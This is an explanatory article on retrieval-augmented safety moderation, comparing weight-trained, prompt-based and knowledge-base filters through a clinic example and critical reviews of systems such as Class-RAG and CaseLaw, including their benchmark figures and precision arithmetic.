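# Retrieval-augmented safety moderation: using a knowledge base to decide what a language model should refuse or filter

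## What it means to look up safety knowledge before answering

Retrieval-augmented safety moderation is a way of deciding what a language model should answer, or what a platform should publish, by checking each request against an external collection of safety knowledge. The collection, called a knowledge base or store, may hold labelled examples, past decisions, written rules or records of past attacks. A judge, which can be a language model or a simple counting rule, receives the entries closest to the request and decides whether to allow, refuse or block it, or send it to a human. The technique uses the same method as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a store for relevant text and gives it to a language model together with the request. Other safety filters rely on knowledge in a model's trained weights or in a fixed set of instructions.

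### One rule and three places to keep it

A clinic might offer its patients an online assistant. The clinic's policy, its written rules for the assistant, permits explanations of general wellness, such as how sleep affects blood pressure, but forbids diagnosis. This example is adapted from the "Medical Advice Shift" in *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to motivate its own system. In the original, a healthcare startup has a safety model trained to refuse all critical medical questions, and then wants to allow wellness explanations. The old model may keep refusing them, while a general-purpose model without that training may provide them but also give a diagnosis.

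The clinic could train its rule into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and Meta's Llama Guard set the early pattern for such models. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and kept the rest for testing. The model receives a list of risk categories and a conversation. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a second line. Changing the wording of the instruction switches it from checking the user's prompt to checking the assistant's response. The six original categories run from violence to criminal planning, and none of them covers medical advice. To add the clinic's rule by training,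 someone has to collect wellness answers and diagnoses, label them, train the model again and redeploy it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, estimate that such a cycle usually takes several days to weeks.

New training can also disturb a model's existing behaviour. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe content on 1.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a related model fine-tuned for medicine, did so on 61.2%. Another medical fine-tune did so on 4.8%, so the damage is avoidable. Both fine-tunes were trained to answer medical questions rather than screen them. Still, a clinic that retrains a model has to retest all of its behaviour, not just the new rule.

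A quicker method is to write the rule into a prompt sent with every request. This is usually called *policy-as-prompt*, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that it appeals to operators because they can change the filter by editing a sentence. Llama Guard already allowed some of this, since its categories are in its prompt. Several later guard models go further and accept free-form policies at run time; *AdaGuard* (2026) names DynaGuard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard among them.

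Putting a written rule in the prompt helps, but the model may not always follow it. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots with and without a prompt telling them to take account of a teenage user. The prompt improved every chatbot and cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. The worst remaining area was medical and therapeutic boundaries, with a 32.0% failure rate. There the chatbots still gave diagnoses, which the clinic wants to prevent. The scoring is strict, since one bad branch of a scenario fails the whole criterion. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 frontier models and 5 guard models on policies supplied in the prompt and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depends on another.

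The clinic's remaining option is to write its rules as entries in a store. One entry might record that the assistant may explain how sleep affects blood pressure, and another that it must refuse a patient who lists symptoms and asks for their cause. If the clinic later hires a doctor to supervise the assistant and wants to permit more, it can edit or add entries without changing the weights or the instructions. In Class-RAG, a Meta system that retrieves labelled examples, Chen and colleagues say such a change takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the system indexes the new entries.

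The three options overlap in practice. A language model judge has its own weights and instructions, and it receives a retrieved rule as text in a prompt. A store therefore changes which text the judge receives for a given request. The results on fixed prompts are a reason to doubt that the verdict will always follow that text.

### The lookup, step by step

The clinic prepares the store before any patient writes in. If the entries come from a long policy document, software first cuts it into short overlapping passages, as CourtGuard does. An embedding model turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. An index of these lists makes the later search fast.

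Now a patient writes: "My father has been tired and thirsty for weeks. Does he have diabetes?" The same embedding model turns this request into a list of numbers, *q*. The system compares *q* with the embedding *v* of each stored entry, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| |*v*|)

A value near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction. Top-k retrieval returns the *k* entries with the highest similarity, and *k* is usually small. Class-RAG retrieves four examples, two safe and two unsafe. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that retrieves 16 past cases from a library of 40,000.

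For the question about the father, the search might return an entry that permits a general explanation of diabetes and another that forbids naming the cause of a patient's symptoms. Both entries closely match the request because they concern the same illness, so the judge has to decide which one applies. Lu and colleagues note that matching by broad similarity can miss the fine distinctions a policy depends on. If the judge correctly picks the second entry, its verdict is to refuse, and the assistant declines to diagnose and suggests an appointment.

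Top-k retrieval returns the *k* nearest entries even when nothing in the store resembles the request. Lu and colleagues therefore give each stored case a minimum similarity. A case below its minimum doesn't affect the verdict, and if no case qualifies, the item goes to a human reviewer.

### Where the check can sit

Class-RAG embeds the user's prompt, so its check can run before the main model has written anything. This avoids generating answers that would be blocked, but it misses problems that appear only in the response. For example, a patient might ask an innocent question about headaches and receive a diagnosis. CourtGuard checks the response, so it could catch the diagnosis, but it has to wait for the model to finish. A product can check both the prompt and the response. *guardscope* (2026) describes toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails, which let developers place checks on input, output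 and execution.

Execution matters once the assistant is an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The clinic's assistant might book appointments or send records, and a harmful action may leave no trace in the conversation. *guardscope* gives the example of ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents and checks an agent's sequence of actions against them. *OSGuard* (2026) shows how such a check works, although its guard is a prompted model that doesn't search a knowledge base. The guard receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. If the action is blocked, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another.

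The model can also do the lookup itself, by consulting a tool or a set of notes. *AgentGuard* (2026) takes this approach for coding agents. Before using a tool, the agent identifies the type of work, selects the matching group of rules and loads only the relevant rule, which keeps the prompt short. No outside component intercepts the action, so it goes ahead even if the agent ignores the rule. This makes the lookup advisory, whereas the gate in OSGuard can stop an action.

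### Retrieving to decide and retrieving to answer

Most readers who know RAG know it as a way to supply facts. The clinic may well keep a library of leaflets on sleep and diet, from which the assistant takes its wellness explanations. Looking up a leaflet helps the assistant answer correctly, but only a lookup in the safety store, which is used to decide whether the assistant should answer at all, counts as safety moderation. Chen and colleagues similarly contrast ordinary RAG, which serves tasks that need factual citation, with retrieval for a classifier, which benefits from the retrieved examples and from how quickly an operator can change them.

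Confusing the two is risky because retrieving facts can itself make a model less safe. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) cites earlier findings that this happens even when the retrieved pages contain no hidden instructions, and that pages can have this effect just by being relevant to the topic. For example, the clinic's diabetes leaflets might lead the assistant to offer a diagnosis.

RAR, a method by Buonocore and Parimbelli described in *PolicyMem* (2026), combines the two uses by adding labelled negative documents to the database that supplies the facts. When a request retrieves one of these documents, the system treats it as a signal to refuse.

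### Measures, and why rare harm makes refusals unreliable

Four measures recur in the experiments. Recall is the share of violating items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get through. Researchers often measure it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. When the filter is the only barrier, the attack success rate is one minus recall.

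Precision depends on how common harmful requests are, which the filter does not control. Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 10,000 requests and 2.7% of them ask for something the policy forbids. That makes 270 harmful requests and 9,730 harmless ones. A filter with 90% recall catches 243 of the harmful requests. If it also wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones, that adds about 487 refusals. Only 243 of about 730 refusals are then correct, a precision of about one in three.

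In general, with *p* for the harmful share, *r* for recall and *f* for the false refusal rate:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table varies the example. A real guard model, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compared 18 guard models. *TRACE* counts both rates as low.

| Filter, per 10,000 requests | Harmful share | Caught | Wrongly refused | Precision |
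|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 5% false refusals | 2.7% | 243 | 487 | 33% |
| PolyGuard-8B's rates in *TRACE* | 2.7% | 244 | 886 | 22% |
| 100% recall, 5% false refusals | 2.7% | 270 | 487 | 36% |
| 90% recall, 1% false refusals | 2.7% | 243 | 97 | 71% |
| 90% recall, 5% false refusals | 9.7% | 873 | 452 | 66% |

Cutting false refusals to 1% more than doubles precision, while perfect recall barely improves it. When harm is rare, most of the gain comes from refusing fewer harmless requests. The last row uses a higher share of harmful requests because real traffic varies. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic user text in 6.8% to 9.7% of the real chatbot conversations it collected, depending on the detector. Toxic wording is only a rough proxy for harmful intent, since a rude patient may have an ordinary question.

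Measured systems show the same arithmetic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that look for signs of attack in the record of an agent's work. One of them scored a random attacked run above a random clean one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs, and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on the harmless runs, and was 11.7% when all of them were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard cases. The clinic should expect many hard cases, because a patient who wants to read about the symptoms of diabetes uses nearly the same words as one who wants a diagnosis. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of harmful requests and the kind of harmless ones.

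### The premises behind the approach

The argument for a searchable store starts from the premise that policies differ by context. Lu and colleagues observe that platforms, cultures and user groups judge the same content differently, and medicine offers examples. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids licensed professionals to let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Such communication includes diagnosis and also reassurance or empathy in response to distress, but the Act exempts public self-help and educational material that does not purport to offer therapy. An Illinois clinic's assistant might therefore break the law by comforting an anxious patient, even if it diagnoses nothing. Illinois is one of seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Utah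 has moved the other way in a different branch of medicine, letting an AI write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The premise looks secure, and it shows that a provider working in many places needs many policies. A store can hold them, but so can a set of prompts.

A second premise, that policies change faster than developers can retrain models, is less certain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states in 2026, but many bills never become law. The boundary between wellness and medicine has changed more slowly. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains when software for a healthy lifestyle falls outside the rules for medical devices. It replaced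 a version from September 2019, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy*. Retraining that takes a few weeks is fast enough when versions are more than six years apart. The premise is stronger for a company that serves many customers with different rules, or for a platform that wants to stop a new kind of attack the same day.

The last premise is that people can edit, inspect and cite a store. A clinic manager can read an entry and correct it, which nobody can do with a model weight. CourtGuard requires its arguments to rest on retrieved policy clauses, and Lu and colleagues store a rationale with each case for later audit. A citation shows what the judge was given, but does not prove that the verdict depended on it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted from a supplied policy only the rules that a conversation violated, which should have changed the verdict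 to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. An easily edited store also lets an attacker slip in false entries, which is called poisoning, and correct entries go out of date if nobody reviews them. The clinic can trust its store only as far as it can trace who wrote each entry, when, and whether anyone checked it.

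## Retrieving labelled examples for a trained judge

Class-RAG combines a store of labelled examples with a judge trained to use them. Meta's researchers tested it on prompts for image generators, where the filter has to decide from a short description whether the generator should produce the image.

### How Class-RAG reaches a verdict

Class-RAG stores prompts in two libraries, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe. Each entry holds the prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label. The embeddings come from DRAGON, a model trained to match queries with relevant passages. For each request, the system retrieves the two nearest entries from each library. It measures the straight-line distance between embeddings instead of the angle, so a smaller number means a closer match.

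Because Class-RAG searches the safe and unsafe libraries separately, the judge always sees examples with both labels. A single search for the four nearest entries might return only unsafe ones when a harmless request touches a sensitive subject. If the clinic used Class-RAG, a question about diabetes would return two questions that the assistant may answer and two that it must refuse. But a question about parking would also return two unsafe examples, which the judge would have to recognise as irrelevant.

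The judge is Llama-3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Meta that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned. It receives an instruction, the four examples with their labels and explanations, and then the request. In training, the correct output began with "safe" or "unsafe", then cited the examples that supported the verdict and gave a few sentences of reasoning. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote this reasoning after seeing the correct label.

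Class-RAG saves time by having the judge answer before it reasons, whereas models usually reason first. In use, the judge generates a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces), and the system takes the probability of the token "unsafe" as a risk score. An operator can then choose the score above which to block a request.

This shortcut limits the transparency that Chen and colleagues attribute to the retrieved examples and explanations. A reviewer can look up which four examples the judge received, but can't tell which of them it relied on, if any, because the judge stops before it writes its citation.

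### Building a library of 7,050 examples

The examples come from CoPro, a set of image prompts that *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) created with a language model. The model wrote prompts about each concept in a list of harmful concepts, such as "murder". It then rewrote every prompt without the harmful concept, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Because the two prompts in a pair share most of their words, the pairs teach a filter to notice the harmful element.

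Class-RAG's training set has 61,128 of these prompts. Putting all of them in the store would fill it with near-duplicates, so Chen and colleagues selected a sample by k-means clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups with similar embeddings. For each concept, they divided the safe and unsafe prompts separately into seven groups each and kept the prompt at the centre of each group. This produced 7,050 examples (3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe), about 12% of the training set. Llama-3-70B then wrote an explanation of up to 50 words for each example.

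Some of the resulting entries are poor. One unsafe example printed in the paper describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel, with the explanation that surgery may trigger or glorify self-harm. A nearly identical sentence about a surgeon's confident hand is labelled "safe". The likely cause is that Liu and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if a model wrote it around a listed concept, even when the result was harmless. Another unsafe entry, about an old man telling tales of his youth, has an error message where its explanation should be. A reader could correct these entries at once, but finding them all would mean reading 7,050 entries.

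### Results on familiar prompts

Chen and colleagues compared Class-RAG with two filters that don't use retrieval. One was the same Llama-3-8B model, fine-tuned on CoPro with a list of harm categories in its prompt. The other was WPIE, a much smaller Meta model already trained on moderation data.

They scored all three by the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering the blocking threshold catches more harmful prompts but usually blocks more harmless ones too, so each threshold has its own precision and recall. The curve plots these pairs, and the area under it summarises them in one number. A score of 1 means some threshold separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. A filter that guesses at random gets a score roughly equal to the share of harmful prompts in the test set.

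| Test set | WPIE | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Class-RAG, original library | Class-RAG, new examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPro, unaltered | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| CoPro, average including altered text | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.938 | – |
| CoPro, new concepts, average including altered text | 0.804 | 0.915 | 0.920 | – |
| I2P++, unaltered | 0.361 | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, unaltered | 0.949 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.985 |

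Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model both score 1.000 on unaltered CoPro prompts, so the test can't show whether retrieval helps. It was probably too easy for any model trained on CoPro. In earlier work by Liu and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter model without such training classified about 75% of CoPro prompts correctly. This suggests that the labels follow a pattern that a model can learn from the training set, and that this pattern may differ from an ordinary reading of what is harmful.

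The researchers then altered the text in eight ways, including changing capitalization, adding typos and merging words. Class-RAG averaged 0.938 across the original and the eight altered versions, compared with 0.908 for the fine-tuned model. Retrieval helped most when the researchers replaced some letters with similar-looking characters, raising the score from 0.697 to 0.805. Retrieval may still match a misspelled prompt to a correctly spelled example of the same request, which would give the judge a readable version to compare it with.

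The advantage was much smaller on concepts absent from the training data, where Class-RAG averaged 0.920 against 0.915 for the fine-tuned model without retrieval and did worse than that model on merged and split words. The advantage also depended on the embeddings. When Chen and colleagues replaced DRAGON with WPIE's embeddings, Class-RAG's average fell to 0.912 on familiar concepts and to 0.901 on new ones, where it was below the fine-tuned model's. The evidence for better robustness is therefore strongest for prompts close to those already in the library.

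### Adding examples for unfamiliar prompts

The main test of the editable store used I2P++, which differs sharply from CoPro. Its harmful half comes from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from a website where people share generated images. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected them for *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) by searching the site for terms related to violence, nudity and other harms, and keeping the prompts behind the closest images. Many of these prompts look innocent, such as one describing veins on an arm forming a rose. An automatic toxicity detector flagged only 1.5% of the I2P prompts. The harm often appears only in the picture, which a text filter does not check. The harmless prompts in I2P++ are captions of ordinary photographs, which Chen and colleagues assume are all safe.

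About 16% of the prompts in I2P++ are harmful, so a random filter would score about 0.16. The fine-tuned model scored 0.165, no better than guessing. The Class-RAG judge scored 0.377 without any examples, but only 0.229 with examples retrieved from its original CoPro library. That library also lowered the judge's score on Unsafe Diffusion, another set of safe and unsafe image prompts, from 0.959 to 0.917.

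Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 examples from I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, again selected by clustering, without changing the judge's weights. The score rose from 0.229 to 0.791 on I2P++ and from 0.917 to 0.985 on Unsafe Diffusion. The paper describes the I2P++ gain as a 245% increase, but the new score is roughly double what the same judge scored with no examples.

The new examples came from the validation portions of the two datasets, and the test prompts came from the rest. The library could therefore contain prompts very similar to the test prompts, even if no prompt appeared in both. The experiment shows that Class-RAG can use examples of a problem that someone has already found and sampled, but not that it can anticipate a new problem. The 0.229 suggests that it can't.

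A simpler explanation for part of the gain may also be that the judge recognises the style of the text and ignores its content. Harmful prompts in I2P++ were written by people asking for artwork, while the harmless ones are plain captions of photographs. Once the library contains both, a request for a painting will tend to retrieve other requests for paintings, which are labelled "unsafe". Chen and colleagues don't report a test with harmless prompts from the image-sharing website, which would distinguish the two explanations.

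### Library size and number of examples

Chen and colleagues reduced the new examples to smaller sets by clustering them again, to see how many were needed. The scores below are averages over original and altered text.

| Examples added to the original 7,050 | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

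One table in the paper gives the last I2P++ average as 0.912, but its rows average 0.677, the figure given in the text.

The first 212 examples brought 60% of the total gain on I2P++ while enlarging the library by only 3%, which is encouraging for an operator with few examples of a new problem. These results suggest that relevance matters more than size, since the original 7,050 examples made results on I2P++ worse, while a few hundred from the right source improved them greatly. Chen and colleagues instead conclude that performance grows with the size of the library, and recommend enlarging it as an inexpensive way to improve moderation. Every addition came from the datasets used for the test, so the experiment can't show what happens when the added examples come from other sources.

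Giving the judge more examples per request also helped. With the enlarged library, the I2P++ average was 0.303 with no examples, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. Going from six to eight added only 0.006. Each extra example lengthens the prompt, which makes every request slower and more expensive to check, whereas a larger library mainly requires more storage and indexing.

### How fast a fix really is

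Chen and colleagues estimate that changing the library takes minutes to hours. That is plausible for the technical step, since indexing a few hundred entries is quick, but the paper doesn't report a timed fix. Retraining the judge was also quick, taking less than 3.5 hours of GPU time on a single machine. If a full retraining cycle still takes days to weeks, most of that time must go into the work before and after training.

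A library edit avoids only some of this work. If the clinic learns that its assistant has been diagnosing rashes, someone still has to find typical requests, decide which are permissible and write the entries. The clinic should then check that the new entries don't block patients who want to know how to care for dry skin. Skipping that check speeds up the fix but makes false refusals more likely. The area under the curve is a poor guide to them because it covers all thresholds, while the clinic uses only one. New entries can shift the judge's scores, so a threshold that worked before an edit may block too much after it.

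The experiment also didn't train the fine-tuned model on the 1,691 examples from the new datasets that Class-RAG received. That would be the most useful comparison, because it would show how much accuracy an operator gains or loses by editing the library instead of retraining. The rise to 0.791 shows that a library edit can work, but not whether it works as well as retraining.

When Chen and colleagues reversed the labels in the library, the judge readily called safe prompts unsafe but rarely called unsafe prompts safe. An operator may therefore find it easier to block something new than to permit something the judge learned to block, such as the clinic's wellness questions.

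### Later systems that retrieve examples

Google has applied a similar method to advertisements. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe a classifier that gives a language model retrieved examples and added reasoning. It relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They report that Google can enforce rules against a new pattern of violation within "O(1) days", meaning a small, roughly constant number of days. This is slower than Meta's minutes to hours, but it covers enforcement against a new pattern, not just updating an index. Days are probably the more realistic figure for an operator planning its response to a new threat.

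Retrieval can still miss a lot of harmful text. In *RAG-Safe*, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026) tested two ordinary retrieval pipelines, one built from commercial services and the other from open-source software with a local Llama 3 model. Both had a recall of 0.44 on unsafe text. At the same recall, the clinic would catch 119 of its 270 harmful requests and miss 151.

RAG-Safe tries to catch more unsafe content by adding reworded examples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, retrieving a more varied set of examples, and setting decision thresholds that favour recall. These changes raised recall to about 0.56, while overall accuracy stayed at about 0.66. The researchers kept each reworded text in the same training or test set as its original, so the system wasn't tested on paraphrases of its training examples. The improvement is little evidence for retrieval itself, because a classifier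 without retrieval behaved similarly. Salinas-Medina and Liu conclude that the gains don't depend on one architecture.

A shared store suits multilingual hate speech detection because many languages have few labelled examples. *RAG and Recall* (Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) describes HS-RAG, which covers English, French and Arabic. Its store combines labelled posts, up to 18,000 per language, with 1,093 Wikipedia documents on subjects such as hate speech and cyberbullying. The judge is Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning, so HS-RAG tests how far retrieval can replace training.

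It replaced part of it. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. They averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, weighting each by its share of the 1,000 test posts in each language.

| Judge | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no examples | 0.640 | 0.598 | 0.453 |
| HS-RAG | 0.692 | 0.762 | 0.892 |
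| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.765 | 0.806 | 0.939 |

HS-RAG beat the model without examples in all three languages, but fine-tuning scored higher than both. The high Arabic averages are misleading because nearly all the Arabic test posts were harmless. The fine-tuned model called almost everything harmless, and its F1 on hateful posts was zero. HS-RAG found some of the hateful posts, but its F1 on them was only 0.18.

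The search often retrieved documents in a different language from the post. English posts retrieved more French documents than English ones, which Mnassri and colleagues attribute to more explicit wording in the French data. Retrieving across languages could help a language with few examples, though the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain came from foreign-language entries. A second version of the system saved time by reusing its earlier answer whenever a new post closely resembled an old one. In French, where it reused answers for 28% of posts, F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.705.

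Retrieved examples can also serve as training data. *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval* (2025) describes a method that searches a multilingual pool for examples similar to a small training set in the target language, then fine-tunes a model on both. The fine-tuned model doesn't need to search the pool for each post. But adding an example to the pool has no effect until someone retrains the model, so this method doesn't allow the quick fixes that motivated Class-RAG.

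### Class-RAG in later comparisons

Class-RAG's scores date from 2024, and its judge is a small model from that time. Researchers have since used it as a baseline for newer systems, with mixed results. Lu and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning and with their own system, which decides by a vote of past cases and beat both. On a version of CoPro with five categories, Class-RAG scored about three percentage points higher than fine-tuning, with precision and recall both about 85%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 1.000, but they show that CoPro is harder when a filter has to name the kind of harm. On Xiaohongshu posts, Class-RAG's lead over fine-tuning shrank to less than one point after a policy change.

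Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) found the opposite order in *CARO*, which tested Chinese posts that include many ambiguous cases of political content and bias. With Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, as the judge, Class-RAG had an average F1 of 75.5, while plain fine-tuning of the same model reached 84.2. DeepSeek V3, a much larger model without moderation training, reached 80.3.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a fixed library often lacks a good comparison for an unfamiliar post. This may explain some of Class-RAG's errors, but it doesn't explain why a plain fine-tuned model, which receives no comparisons, did better. The retrieved examples may have made the judge less accurate, as the CoPro library did on I2P++. Both re-tests also come from teams that were promoting a rival system and had to adapt Class-RAG to a new model and new data.

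CARO uses retrieval only during training. A reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, first writes analyses that compare each training post with similar labelled posts. The researchers prompt R1 to revise any analysis that reached the wrong label, then fine-tune a smaller model on the results. Further training rewards the smaller model for making such comparisons explicit. In use, the smaller model generates its own comparison cases instead of searching a store. The method raised average F1 to 89.2 but uses about 333 extra tokens per post. Because the knowledge is in the model's weights, it can't be edited as quickly as a store can.

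## Deciding by a vote of past cases

Class-RAG retrieves past examples but leaves the verdict to a language model, which may not use them. CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues built for Xiaohongshu, replaces the model's verdict with a vote, choosing the most common label among the most similar past cases.

### From post to verdict

Before the vote, an extraction model called NoteCap turns each Xiaohongshu post, which may combine text, images, video and speech, into five text fields. One field holds six to eight suspicious passages copied from the post, because a summary might drop the words that make the post hostile. Another states the post's core claim in about 150 to 200 words. The others record the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint.

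The system embeds these fields and retrieves the 16 nearest of its 40,000 cases, each with its own similarity threshold. Case *i*, with similarity *s*ᵢ and threshold *τ*ᵢ, counts as one vote for its label if *s*ᵢ ≥ *τ*ᵢ. If two labels get the same number of votes, the one whose counted cases have the higher mean similarity wins. The post goes to a human if the labels are still tied or if no case meets its threshold.

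The models and the voting rule stay fixed, so an operator changes verdicts by editing the library. A reviewer can also see which cases produced a verdict and repeat the count by hand, which isn't possible with Class-RAG. The rationale stored with each case doesn't affect the vote.

### A worked vote

Suppose the clinic uses this method with five cases instead of 16, and a patient asks how much salt a person with high blood pressure can eat. The last column of the table shows the verdict that would result if the clinic moved that one threshold just far enough to include or exclude the case.

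| Case | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Votes? | Verdict if this changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.85 | refuse | yes | allow, 2 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | refuse | no | refuse, on a 2–2 tie |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.80 | allow | yes | refuse, on a 1–1 tie |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | allow | yes | refuse, on a 1–1 tie |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | refuse | no | refuse, on a 2–2 tie |

Three of the five cases can vote, and they allow the request by 2 to 1. Without thresholds, all five would vote and the request would be refused by 3 to 2. The closest case is labelled "refuse" but is outvoted, because similarity only affects which cases can vote and how ties are broken. If the second case could also vote, for example, the vote would be tied at 2 to 2, and the request would be refused because the two refusals have a higher mean similarity (0.895) than the two permissions (0.845).

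If the clinic decides that it should have refused the fourth case, it can change just that label, and the verdict becomes "refuse", 2 to 1. The new label also counts in every later vote that includes that case, so a single correction or mistake can change many verdicts.

Lu and colleagues set each threshold by testing how different values affect the share of violating posts caught and the share of safe posts wrongly flagged. Cases whose risk is only implied get higher thresholds, so they influence only very similar posts. The tests use 5,000 validation posts. If each post retrieves 16 cases from a library of 40,000, a case comes up only twice on average. Many thresholds must therefore rest on little evidence of how the case affects a real vote.

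### Results under the original policy

The main benchmark, MFO-RedNotes, contains 50,000 public posts from one risk domain, antagonism between men and women. Twenty expert moderators graded them as safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. For example, a controversial opinion in a restrained tone is low-risk, and explicit abuse is high-risk. In each of five rounds, reviewers relabeled a random 10% of the posts without seeing the original labels, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. The researchers used 40,000 posts for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

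The evaluation compared CaseLaw with five baselines. Three used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general-purpose language model: one with only the policy in its prompt, one with retrieved examples and one with fine-tuning. The other two were Class-RAG and Llama Guard. The averages below give the four risk levels equal weight.

| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Recall on high-risk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
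| Policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 64.9% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2% | 76.6% | 76.2% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 90.1% |

CaseLaw had the highest precision and recall at every risk level. Its lead over the best baseline ranged from 1.5 percentage points, for recall on low-risk posts, to 11.8 points, for recall on high-risk posts. The most informative baseline used the same library as CaseLaw but had a language model decide from retrieved examples. It scored almost 20 points lower, which suggests that counting the labels of past cases can work better than having an untrained model read them. Llama Guard's result is less informative because the researchers had to map its general safety categories onto four levels of gender antagonism.

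These figures would look different on ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless. CaseLaw labelled 88.3% of safe posts as safe, and either gave the other 11.7% a risk level or sent them to a human. At that rate, the clinic's 9,730 harmless requests would produce about 1,140 false alarms or referrals, against 270 harmful requests in total. Lu and colleagues define a measure of how many posts the system decides without human help but don't report a figure for it, so an operator can't tell from the paper how many reviewers the system would need.

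CaseLaw also did well outside its own domain. On 5,000 CoPro prompts, split equally among safe, sexual, hateful, violent and shocking categories, it averaged 90.0% precision and 89.9% recall, about five points more than Class-RAG, the best baseline on average. On comments from three Reddit communities, CaseLaw beat the best baseline by 4.2 to 10.2 points.

Using the votes of 16 retrieved cases instead of four raised recall from 76% to 88% on safe posts and from 73% to 82% on the risky levels. Increasing the number to 24 changed no figure by more than two points.

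### How the vote differs from legal precedent

The name CaseLaw suggests a comparison with courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes precedent as following an earlier decision because the later case is the same in all relevant respects. This makes decisions more consistent and lets people predict how a court will decide. CaseLaw offers some of both benefits, since near-identical posts will usually get the same verdict and the platform can cite the cases behind it.

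A court has to decide which similarities between cases are relevant, and it does so by looking at reasons. A knife may be like a gun in a dispute about weapons and like a teaspoon in a dispute about cutlery. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a trustee wrongly gives away property held for someone else. The court rules that the recipient must return it, despite her good faith, because she paid nothing for it. Later courts can see from this ruling which facts mattered. CaseLaw doesn't use its stored rationales this way, and it measures similarity the same way whatever question the moderator faces.

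Courts can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because a new fact justifies a different result. For example, if a later recipient had already used the property to secure a loan, a court might let her keep it. A threshold in CaseLaw can also exclude a case, but only because it is too far away, not because an important fact differs.

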